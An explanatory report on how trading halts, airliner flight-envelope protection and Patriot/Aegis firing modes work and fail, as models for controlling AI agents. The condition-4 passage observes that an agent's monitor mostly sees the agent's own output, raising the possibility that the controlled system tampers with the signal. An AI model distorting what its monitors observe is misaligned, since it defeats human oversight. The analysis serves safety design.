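# Where trading, aviation and air-defense safeguards fail to transfer to AI agents

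## How do the safeguards in trading, aviation and air defense work, and what do they depend on?

Stock exchanges, airliners and air-defense weapons all rely partly on automated systems that act faster than their operators can follow, and each field has built safeguards for them. Exchanges stop trading when prices fall too far in a day. The flight computers of a modern Airbus limit the pilot's commands to keep the aircraft within safe speeds and angles. Air-defense crews decide beforehand which targets a weapon may engage without a further order. Engineers and policymakers often propose these safeguards as models for AI agents. Whether the safeguards suit agents depends on what they need to work in their own fields.

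An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, accounts or other software so that its outputs become actions without a person approving each one. For example, a language model that only answers customers' questions about refunds becomes an agent when it gets access to the payment system and can issue refunds itself.

People can control such a system in three broad ways. Pacing limits how fast a running system may act. For example, a mail server can pace an agent by accepting no more than twenty messages an hour from it. Halting stops a system that is already running, as when a company withdraws an agent's password in the middle of a task. The halt can be automatic, as with a circuit breaker, or triggered on demand by a person or an authority, as with a kill switch. Bounding limits in advance what a system can do, reach or spend, just as a prepaid card with $200 on it limits what its holder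 can spend.

A trigger is the measured condition that sets off a safeguard, such as a 7% fall in a stock index. An envelope is the set of states in which engineers know a system is safe, defined by measurable limits such as an airliner's ranges of speed, angle and load. A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a system alone without it causing further harm. For example, an elevator stuck between floors with its brakes on is in a safe state.

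### Trading halts and price bands

Market-wide circuit breakers in the United States date from 1988, the year after the October 1987 crash. They halt trading in all listed stocks and options at once to give traders time to assess what is happening. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator, made the current version permanent in its order *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) says the halts are for declines severe enough to exhaust liquidity, meaning that too few buyers remain for those who want to sell.

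Trading halts across the market when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops trading for at least 15 minutes. A fall of 20% (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, so if prices keep falling after a Level 1 halt, there is no further market-wide halt until the total fall reaches 13%. On March 16, 2020, the index kept falling after a Level 1 halt and came close to the Level 2 threshold, reaching 12.18% below the previous close, according to the SEC.

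A halt stops trading but leaves most orders in place. On the NYSE, traders can still cancel or change waiting orders and enter new ones for the auction that will restart trading. The exchange cancels waiting orders that cannot take part in that auction. After the 15 minutes, the auction uses the waiting orders in each stock to set a single price. A market maker, a firm with a duty to keep trading in that stock orderly, can run the auction by hand if conditions call for it, and the stock may then reopen somewhat late.

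Trading halts when the index reaches a threshold set in a rule that the exchanges wrote and the SEC approved, so nobody on a trading floor decides whether to halt. People still prepare for the halt. On each of the four days in March 2020 when the index hit Level 1, the exchanges opened a conference call with regulators and clearing organizations before the halt began and kept it open until every stock was trading again.

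A single stock can collapse on a day when the index barely moves. For that case the exchanges run the Limit Up/Limit Down Plan, or LULD Plan, which the SEC first approved in 2012. It followed the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when the market fell 9% and then rebounded. The plan works in short steps:

1. Two data processors compute a reference price for each stock, the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes.
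2. They set a band around it: reference price ± (reference price × percentage). For large stocks above $3 the percentage is 5%, and for most smaller ones it is 10%. A large stock with a reference price of $25 gets a band from $23.75 to $26.25.
3. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band.
4. If the best offer to sell drops to the lower edge, or the best bid to buy rises to the upper edge, the stock enters a "limit state". Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or withdraw the quotes at the edge.
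5. If they do not, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five.

Most limit states end at the fourth step. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses for the year, or about one pause for every nine limit states. The bands therefore mainly restrict how fast a price can move, and only occasionally lead to a pause.

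Because the reference price follows the market, the bands respond only to how fast a price moves. Suppose a large stock loses 1% smoothly every five minutes. Its price is never more than a percent or two below the reference price, so it never touches a 5% band, yet it would lose more than half its value over the 78 five-minute periods of a trading day. The market-wide breakers measure from a fixed point, the previous close, so they do catch a slow slide, but only if the whole index falls.

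The exchanges plan looser safeguards for overnight trading. Several have permission to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved overnight price bands, expected to start on December 6, 2026. The bands are roughly 20% away from recent prices, and trading does not pause automatically when a stock reaches one. The listing exchange may still halt a stock at its discretion, in which case the stock stays halted for the rest of the overnight session. The SEC reasoned that few people trade at night and that a stock can reopen more safely in a later session with more buyers and sellers.

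### Flight-envelope protection

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) exceeds a critical value. Flying too fast also has dangers, such as loads that damage the structure. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) describes the flight envelope as the operating limits beyond which control of the aircraft or the strength of its structure may be at risk. Since the A320 in 1988, the flight computers in Airbus airliners have included protection against leaving this envelope.

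Fly-by-wire control makes the protection possible. In older aircraft, the pilot's controls move the control surfaces through cables and hydraulic valves. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends a signal to computers, which move the surfaces. *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the aviation-safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, describes the A330's system. Five computers receive the stick position along with airspeed, altitude, attitude, acceleration and other data. In the normal mode, called "normal law", the pilot uses the stick to request a load factor (the force on the aircraft as a multiple of gravity), and the computers work out which surface movements will produce it.

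Stall protection engages when the angle of attack passes a first value, called alpha-prot. The stick can then command an angle only up to a second value, alpha-max, even if the pilot pulls all the way back. The autopilot disconnects if it was on. If the aircraft needs more energy, a function called alpha floor can push the engines to full takeoff thrust. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321neo XLR require that no pilot maneuver can stall the aircraft while the system works normally.

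Similar limits apply to pitch and bank. For the A350, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) on load-factor limiting give them as 30 degrees nose-up, 15 degrees nose-down and 67 degrees of bank. The system also stops the pilot from exceeding the structure's design load factor, even on purpose.

That last feature removes a reserve that most older aircraft had, since they could pull harder than their design limit over part of the flight envelope. The FAA noted that some pilots had come to count on this reserve in extreme emergencies, such as avoiding a collision. It allowed the limit but required that, with flaps retracted and at normal operating speeds, the pilot still be able to command at least 2.5 times the force of gravity. A companion document, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) on the A350's limits in general, requires that each protection come in smoothly and not get in the way when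 the pilot needs to change course, speed or attitude.

All of this depends on sensors. When they fail or disagree, the computers cannot tell where the aircraft is in its envelope, and they fall back to modes with fewer protections:

- In alternate law, part of the protection remains. After milder failures the limits on load factor and bank angle stay, while the hard stop before a stall gives way to a nose-down tendency at low speed and an audible stall warning. After worse ones, such as faults in two air-data units, the bank limit goes too.
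- In direct law, the surfaces follow the stick directly and every protection is gone.
- Mechanical backup, through the trim system and the rudder pedals, lets the pilots hold the aircraft level while they restart the computers.

Sources differ on how many failures it takes to lose normal law. Airbus states that no single system failure removes the protections and that only certain combinations of failures can. SKYbrary lists single faults on the A330, including the failure of one air-data unit, that lead to the milder form of alternate law.

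Air France Flight 447, an A330, crashed on June 1, 2009. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reported that French investigators concluded ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft dropped into alternate law. The two copilots had to take control while the instruments were unreliable, and their inputs destabilized the flight path.

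Airbus has since made the handover less abrupt. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a backup speed that the computers estimate without the airspeed probes, mainly from angle of attack, load factor, weight and wing configuration. The estimate is accurate to within 15 knots. The autopilot originally needed at least two independent airspeed sources that agreed, but with the update it can keep flying on the estimate alone. If even the estimate is missing and the flaps and landing gear are up, the autopilot holds the aircraft level on a constant heading, and the automatic thrust system aims for the middle of the flight envelope.

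On the Boeing 777, the controls become harder to move as the aircraft nears a limit, and the pilots get visual and audible warnings, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed the limit. Airbus lets the computer override the pilots in normal law and returns authority to them as failures accumulate.

### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is the US Army's long-range ground-based defense against aircraft and missiles. Aegis is the combat system aboard US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Both can fire without an order for each shot, and their crews can choose how much of this automation to allow.

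A Patriot engagement starts when the radar detects an object and tracks its position, speed, height and heading. The system also sends a coded radio query, and friendly aircraft with working equipment send back the right reply. Software compares the track with stored profiles. A ballistic missile, for instance, comes down on a steep, fast path that no airplane flies, and the software can predict where it will land. The software then ranks the threats and calculates when an interceptor could reach each one.

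In semi-automatic mode, the system launches only when an operator orders an engagement. In automatic mode, it launches at any track that meets the criteria, while operators watch their displays and can order it to hold or cease fire. Automatic mode suits ballistic missiles best because they leave the least time to respond and look least like friendly aircraft.

Commanders above the battery set a further limit, the weapons control status, which applies whichever mode the crew has chosen. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defense or on a direct order.

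Aegis has finer levels of automation. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, describes four modes in *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, a person carries out each engagement. In Semi-Auto, software works out how to hit the target and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the work, but a person must still act before launch. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at any tracked object that meets conditions the crew entered beforehand, unless the crew stops it. These conditions, called "doctrine statements", can include a target's speed, altitude and direction. A separate fire-inhibit switch blocks all launches.

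Of the last two modes, Auto SM launches only if the crew acts, while Auto-Special launches unless the crew stops it. How much the crew's veto protects against a mistaken launch depends on their chance of noticing the wrong target in time.

Holding fire is also less safe in air defense than halting trading is on an exchange. It protects a friendly aircraft misidentified as an enemy, but it leaves the ship undefended if the radar track is an incoming missile. The navy has an automatic mode because failing to fire can be disastrous.

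| Safeguard | Measured quantity | Threshold | Action | Safe state | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breakers | One-day fall in the S&P 500 | 7%, 13%, 20% | Halt for at least 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day | No trades; most orders wait | Exchanges, under rules the SEC approved |
| Single-stock bands | Distance from the five-minute average price | 5% or 10% for most stocks above $3 | Block trades outside the band; pause after 15 seconds at its edge | Five-minute pause, then reopening | Data processors set the band; the listing exchange declares the pause |
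| Airbus envelope protection | Angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank, load factor | For example, 67 degrees of bank | Limit the pilot's command; add thrust | Steady flight inside the envelope | Computers in normal law; pilots increasingly after failures |
| Patriot and Aegis firing modes | A track's speed, height and path; reply to the radio query | Criteria set before the engagement | Recommend a shot, or fire | Hold fire, if the target is no threat | Crew approves each shot, or can veto it |

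### Six conditions

These safeguards share little machinery, but they lean on the same things. Six conditions have to hold, more or less, for any of them to work:

1. A measurable quantity tracks the harm.
2. People know the bad region in advance.
3. The signal comes early enough: detection, decision and action together take less time than the harm.
4. The controlled system does not tamper with the signal.
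5. A safe state exists, and the system can reach it.
6. Someone controls every channel through which the system acts.

Condition 1 concerns proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for harms nobody can measure directly. The three fields' proxies differ greatly in quality. Angle of attack is close to the harm because physics ties it to the stall. A fall in the S&P 500 is a looser proxy for vanishing liquidity, because prices can drop 7% on bad news while plenty of buyers remain. Air defense is the hardest case because the harm depends partly on what the people in or behind an approaching object intend, and radar measures only how the object moves.

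Condition 2 is that someone can set the limit before the system crosses it. Aircraft designers can do this from structural calculations and flight tests, and the FAA also requires them to leave a margin beyond the nominal limit for turbulence and manufacturing tolerances. Exchanges can't derive their limits from physics, and have had to revise them several times. The first circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 250 and 400 points, which in 1988 meant 12% and 19%. By 1996, stock prices had risen so much that the same point drops equaled only 4.5% and 7%. Exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points the next year, and on October 27, 1997 the market hit both, at declines of 4.54% and 7.18% that the industry thought too small to justify a halt. Exchanges then switched to percentage limits, the lowest of which was 10%. The 9% plunge of 2010 didn't trigger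 a halt, and in 2012 the SEC approved the lower limits used today.

The threshold for halting the market is therefore a judgment that people revise after each surprise. They can revise it because the surprises are visible and always measured in the same unit. For example, the working group that reviewed the 2020 halts could count 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 had fallen at least 7% during trading.

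Condition 3 can be written as an inequality:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

The first term is the detection lag, the time from the start of harm until someone able to act notices it. The second is the time to choose a response, and the third is the time for the response to take effect. The right side is the time from the start of harm until stopping no longer helps.

Designers gain time by placing the trigger short of the damage. If the measured quantity moves toward the damaging value at a steady rate, then

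time gained = (distance from trigger to damage) ÷ (rate of approach)

Under the FAA's rules for the A321neo XLR, if the stall protection fails in icing conditions, the aircraft must still warn the pilot at least 3 knots, or 3%, above the stalling speed. If the aircraft is slowing by one knot per second, a standard rate in the agency's tests, a 3-knot margin gives the pilot three seconds to hear the warning, understand it and push the stick forward. A computer that reads the angle of attack continuously can respond in that time much more easily.

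A warship has just as little time to respond. A radar mounted 20 meters up cannot detect a missile flying 5 meters above the sea until the missile is about 28 kilometers away, because the curve of the earth hides it. At 300 meters per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about a minute and a half. At three times the speed of sound, it arrives in under half a minute, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it.

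All three fields satisfy the inequality by having people make the decision beforehand, so that t(decide) is almost zero when the moment comes. On March 16, 2020, the S&P 500 reached its 7% trigger for a trading halt at 9:30:01, one second after the market opened. No committee could have met that quickly, but the halt had already been decided. A decision made in advance covers only the situations its makers foresaw, which brings us back to condition 2.

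Condition 4 is easy to overlook because nobody in aviation has reason to doubt it. Ice can block a speed probe, but the resulting error is accidental. Engineers deal with such errors by fitting several sensors and comparing their readings, which works as long as the sensors do not all fail together. Flight 447 lost its protections when ice affected more than one probe at once, and Airbus later addressed this problem with a speed estimate from different instruments.

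This condition is weaker on an exchange, because traders produce the prices that set off the halt and know where the trigger lies. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended moving Level 1 to 10%. It cited evidence from China that selling grew as the market neared a 7% limit because traders rushed to finish before the halt. The working group on the 2020 halts found no such "magnet effect" in the United States. On one day that March the index fell by at most 6.07%, and on the days with halts its largest loss varied between 7% and 13%. These few days all come from one crisis, but they suggest that traders were not simply rushing to sell before a halt.

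In air defense, the deception comes from the enemy, who may jam a radar or send decoys. That is a serious problem for the crew, but condition 4 concerns the system that the safeguard controls, which here is the weapon. A Patriot battery cannot want to fire, and its software does not disguise a track to get a launch past its operators. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the sensor is a monitor, which is software or a person that watches the agent's actions or reasoning for signs of harm. Much of what a monitor sees is the agent's own output.

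Condition 5 looks simplest on an exchange, because when trading stops, everyone still owns what they owned a minute before. But an investor who urgently needs cash cannot sell during a halt, and a halt is safe only because the reopening auction provides an orderly way out of it. The overnight rules reflect this by making a halted stock wait for a later session if too few traders are present for a good reopening.

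An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its safe state is level flight at a moderate speed, which the computers or the pilots have to maintain. A system whose safe state needs active control cannot rely on a switch that cuts the power. The air-defense crew is in an even harder position, because whether holding fire is safe depends on what the target is, and the crew is unsure of that.

The circuit breakers are market-wide because of Condition 6. If one exchange stopped trading alone, its customers could send their orders to another. In March 2020 the halts covered more than 9,000 stocks and about 900,000 series of options. Some options exchanges reacted late, and about 5,000 options trades went through after the four halts had begun, according to the SEC. The exchanges nullified these trades, so they did not permanently transfer any money. This was possible because the exchanges and the clearing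 organizations control the records that every trade passes through. Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date, trade on separate exchanges, and those exchanges changed their own limits afterward to match the 7% level in stocks.

An Airbus meets the same condition through its wiring. The pilot's commands reach the control surfaces through the flight computers, so any limit set in the computers also limits what the aircraft can do. Similarly, a launcher cannot fire a missile while its fire-inhibit switch is set, whatever the software recommends.

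Some safeguards don't need all six conditions. The first four describe a trigger and its signal, and a limit fixed in advance needs neither. A broker's cap on the size of any single order works whether or not anyone can recognize a crash, and a prepaid card with a $200 balance runs out at $200 however the holder uses it. Such limits depend mostly on condition 6, because a cap on one account doesn't limit a second account that nobody knows about.

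## How reliable are these safeguards in their own fields?

Trading halts, flight protections and air-defense controls have all failed at times, and in some of the worst cases the safeguard itself caused the damage. A fair comparison with AI agents has to include these failures, because agents would look unreliable next to any safeguard assumed to always work. But the record is biased toward failures, because investigators document crashes in detail, while a stall that the flight computers prevent usually goes unreported. The cases below are therefore better evidence of how the safeguards fail than of how often they do.

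The last column of the table gives the conditions that did not hold, numbered as in the previous section.

| Case | What happened | Conditions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447, 2009 | Iced probes removed the stall protection | 1 (signal tracks harm), 3 (enough time) |
| Flash crash, 2010 | A five-second pause preceded the recovery in futures; separate pauses at many firms drained the stock market of buyers | 1 (signal tracks harm), 5 (safe state), 6 (control of every channel) |
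| China, January 2016 | A new breaker closed the market twice in four days | 2 (bad region known), 4 (no tampering with the signal) |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | A faulty sensor set off a harmful correction | 1 (signal tracks harm) |
| US trading halts, March 2020 | Four halts, each followed by an orderly reopening | None seriously |
| A320 recall, 2025 | Corrupted data reached the flight controls | None of the six covers it |
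| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft | 1 (signal tracks harm), 2 (bad region known), 3 (enough time) |

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

US stocks were already falling on news of the European debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC (2010), in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, reconstructed what followed. (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates futures.)

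The fund used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This pacing rule relies on heavy trading being a sign that there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

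The program sold contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. After a minute in which 20,000 contracts traded, it would sell 1,800. If traders swapped the same contracts among themselves until the minute's volume reached 100,000, it would sell 9,000, even though no new buyer had arrived. The program finished the whole sale in about 20 minutes. The same fund had made an earlier sale of this kind partly by hand and with programs that also adjusted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

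CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the worst three and a half minutes, and more than half of its own sales while prices were rising. The staffs' figures are consistent with the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts, less than half its total, by 2:45. How much the fund contributed to the crash is therefore open to argument, but its pacing rule was clearly flawed because it let the program sell faster as buyers disappeared.

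By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. The exchange's Stop Logic, software meant to prevent cascades of falling prices, then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the next three minutes, according to CME Group's testimony.

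One recovery after a pause isn't proof that the pause caused it, and CME has an interest in crediting its own software. But the CFTC and SEC staffs also thought the pause had helped. It probably helped by giving buyers a few seconds to come back, not by removing the seller, since the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51.

The stock market did much worse. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. The systems paused at about 2:45, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real or the result of a data error, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some of the trades. Several feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms came back with less attractive prices, and a significant number left the market altogether.

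Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder quotes as low as a penny, which market makers had posted only to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. Two minutes after the futures had started to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds.

Leaving the market was a safe state for any one firm, but when many firms left together, the market had no buyers, and nobody could coordinate their pauses. The exchanges reversed some of the losses by canceling over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, but only those at least 60% away from the price at 2:40. An investor who had sold at half price still bore the loss.

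The New York Stock Exchange also had its own slowdown mechanism. When a stock became volatile, "liquidity replenishment points" briefly moved it from fast electronic trading to an auction. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported the regulators' early hypothesis that these slowdowns had made the fall worse because orders could go to other exchanges that did not slow down. Little evidence supports this. The exchanges canceled no trades made on the NYSE, and about 83% of the securities with canceled trades did not trade there at all. In their final account, the regulators' staffs emphasized the firms' own pauses instead. The NYSE maintained that its slowdowns had been useful, but it retired them when the limit up-limit down bands arrived, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* reported.

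The price bands gave every exchange the same rule for a falling stock. But they do not limit how much a firm's faulty software can trade, which was the problem at the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both levels that day and again on January 7, when the whole session lasted about half an hour, including the pause. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, count this failure among the reasons exchanges have come to prefer short interruptions in single stocks.

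The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, a small further fall would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to get out had good reason to sell immediately. The thresholds were also low for a market as volatile as China's, where a single stock could move by 10% in a day before reaching its own limit. But the breaker can't have caused all of the selling, because Chinese stocks kept falling for much of January after it was removed.

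American exchanges leave more room between Level 1 and Level 2, at six percentage points. None of the four halts in March 2020 was followed by another the same day. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges studied trades and quotes around these halts and found that, on average, returns stabilized after trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. However, the federation is the exchanges' trade body, and nobody can observe what would have happened on those days without the halts.

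Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is less sure that the halts were needed. In an MIT Sloan article, Chen asked whether it made sense to stop the market so often during a major fundamental shock. In 2010, many stocks were clearly mispriced, and their prices recovered within minutes. In March 2020, a pandemic was closing much of the economy, and investors had good reason to pay less for stocks. A halt could give them time to think, but it couldn't change the bad news. So the market's continued fall after some of the halts isn't a sign that they failed, and an orderly reopening isn't strong evidence that they were necessary.

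### The magnet effect

If a circuit breaker's threshold draws prices toward it when they get close, the breaker makes a trading halt more likely. The working group on the 2020 halts looked for this "magnet effect."

A simplified example shows the logic. Say an investor needs to sell today. Selling at once means accepting a discount d. Waiting costs nothing unless a halt comes first, in which case the investor is stuck and loses C. If p is the probability of a halt, it pays to sell at once when

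p × C > d

If selling now means accepting a 1% discount and being unable to sell during a halt means losing 4%, an investor sells once the chance of a halt exceeds 25%. The sale lowers the price slightly, which raises the chance of a halt and leads some other investors to sell too.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a much fuller model, in which investors trade over time and know that trading may halt. As the market nears the threshold, volatility rises sharply, which makes a halt more likely. Trading activity also jumps, and returns skew toward large losses. Their analysis of market data supports these predictions. An earlier version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), also found that a circuit breaker tends to lower the stock price.

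In this model, the circuit breaker's overall effect on welfare depends on which motive for trading matters more, sharing risk or irrational speculation. The breaker hurts investors who trade to share risk, because it blocks trades that would have made both sides better off, but it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found no magnet effect in 3,271 interruptions on two major European exchanges. Trading became less aggressive and less volatile as prices approached the threshold, and price changes reversed before interruptions triggered by falling prices. The results were the same whether the exchange published its thresholds or kept them secret. This comparison is the best part of the study because traders can only race toward a threshold if they know where it is.

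Both findings may be right, because they concern different kinds of halt. The European interruptions are short and stop one stock, so C is small and few investors would pay much to avoid being stuck. China's second threshold closed the entire market until the next day. But Clapham points out that even a short interruption is long for a high-frequency trader, which somewhat weakens this explanation.

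In March 2020, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the 15-minute market-wide halts, according to WFE. But such halts are so rare that most research has had to use single stocks or futures, and Sifat and Mohamad describe the results as inconsistent across exchanges with different rules.

Changing what triggers a halt might also weaken the magnet effect. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, the effect arises because investors anticipate a halt. The paper finds that tying the halt to a level of volatility instead of a price reduces the side effects.

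### Aircraft with faulty data

Air France 447 lost its stall protection because its flight computers no longer had a reliable airspeed. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, explains the logic in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). An A330 has three separate airspeed measurements, and the computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law, a control mode without that stall protection. They also switch if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

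The vote between airspeed readings fails when ice crystals block several probes at once. In an example the BEA gives, the indicated speed of an aircraft cruising at 80% of the speed of sound drops from 272 knots to 97. Blockages of this kind usually clear within a minute or two, but Flight 447 had already stalled when the captain got back to the cockpit, about a minute and a half after the speeds went wrong. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, and all 228 people aboard died.

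The pilots lost the protection in cruise, where they had little room for error because the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning. The BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it and never recognized the stall.

The stall warning still worked in alternate law, but not at very low measured speeds. The computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to be reliable. This rule prevents false alarms, but Flight 447 stalled so deeply that its measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed rose and the warning came back.

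Boeing's 737 MAX had the opposite problem, a safeguard that kept acting on bad data. The safeguard, MCAS, pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Indonesia's investigators found that MCAS had relied on a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor and that Boeing had not disclosed the system, according to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines with 157 people aboard, crashed the following March after MCAS again pushed the nose down.

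The first crash had other causes besides MCAS. The sensor had caused similar trouble on the aircraft's previous flight, but the crew reported it incompletely and mechanics did not fix the fault. The investigators also criticized the US regulator's certification of the aircraft and a series of errors by the airline's pilots and mechanics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

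A false alarm on an exchange delays traders by 15 minutes, but one in MCAS pointed an airliner at the ground. A safeguard should require better evidence when its action is more dangerous, yet MCAS acted on a single sensor. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and does nothing unless they agree. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* adds that the new version activates only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots can always overpower it with the control column. These last two changes restrict what MCAS can do, so they limit the damage even if both sensors are wrong.

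If a safeguard requires sensors to agree, its protection is lost when they disagree, as had already happened on Flight 447. Designers can trade this risk against the risk of acting on a faulty sensor, or they can add a different kind of sensor, as Airbus did for its backup speed reading.

A more recent case involved the computers rather than the sensors. On October 30, 2025, JetBlue 1230, an A320-family aircraft, suddenly lost altitude and diverted to Tampa, with 15 reported injuries. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls need. The autopilot stayed on and the loss of altitude was brief, but in the worst case the elevators, which pitch the aircraft up or down, could have moved without a command and overstressed the structure, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025).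 EASA, the European aviation regulator, traced the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers.

None of the six conditions covers a malfunction in the safeguard itself. On an Airbus, for example, every command passes through the flight computers, so an error in those computers can reach the control surfaces.

On November 28, 29 days after the flight, EASA issued an emergency directive and Airbus asked airlines for immediate changes to software or hardware. Industry sources put the number of affected jets at about 6,000, more than half of the global A320 fleet, according to Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). One flight with no deaths led to this fast response because thousands of aircraft shared the same design and regulators could ground them.

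### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft within two weeks. On March 23, a US battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed they were its target.

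The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered the many such missiles in use around the world rather than just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's equipment for answering the coded radio query had probably failed, and the battery lacked its normal communications link to headquarters, which might have had better information. The crew had about a minute to decide. A person approved the shot but had little to rely on besides the software's classification.

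On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but the track was false. An officer ordered the launchers into a ready state without ordering anyone to fire. The people in charge believed they could still decide whether to fire, but they had left the battery in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

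The Patriots also defended against missiles as intended. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that they had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties in an area with 60 Patriot units, which gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If there were two million such chances, for example, the two shootdowns would amount to one error per million, but even an error rate that low can kill people when a system makes enough decisions.

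The task force nevertheless criticized the poor performance of the radio identification system and an operating style in which crews had learned to trust the software, rather than putting the deaths down to chance. Both problems are hard to see in peacetime exercises, where the sky is less crowded and few tracks are ambiguous.

A piloted fighter reportedly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, so those losses, unlike the ones in 2003, provide little evidence about automated air defense.

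### Slow and hidden harm in markets

The cases so far have mostly involved harm that someone could see within minutes. AI agents can also cause harm that stays hidden or builds up slowly, a problem markets have always faced. A trader may manipulate prices or trade on inside information for years without causing the 7% market fall that triggers a trading halt.

Trading safeguards can miss spoofing. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders that they plan to cancel. Other traders see what looks like selling pressure and lower their prices. The spoofer buys, then cancels the sell orders. Each order looks ordinary when it arrives, and the price may move by only a fraction of a percent, too little to trip a circuit breaker.

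Exchanges and regulators therefore handle this kind of harm by keeping records and punishing offenders afterward, rather than relying on halts. In 2011, for example, British regulators fined the Canadian firm Swift Trade £8 million for layering, a form of spoofing that uses orders at several prices. In 2012 the SEC ordered American exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, which tracks each order from entry to execution or cancellation and links it to the customer.

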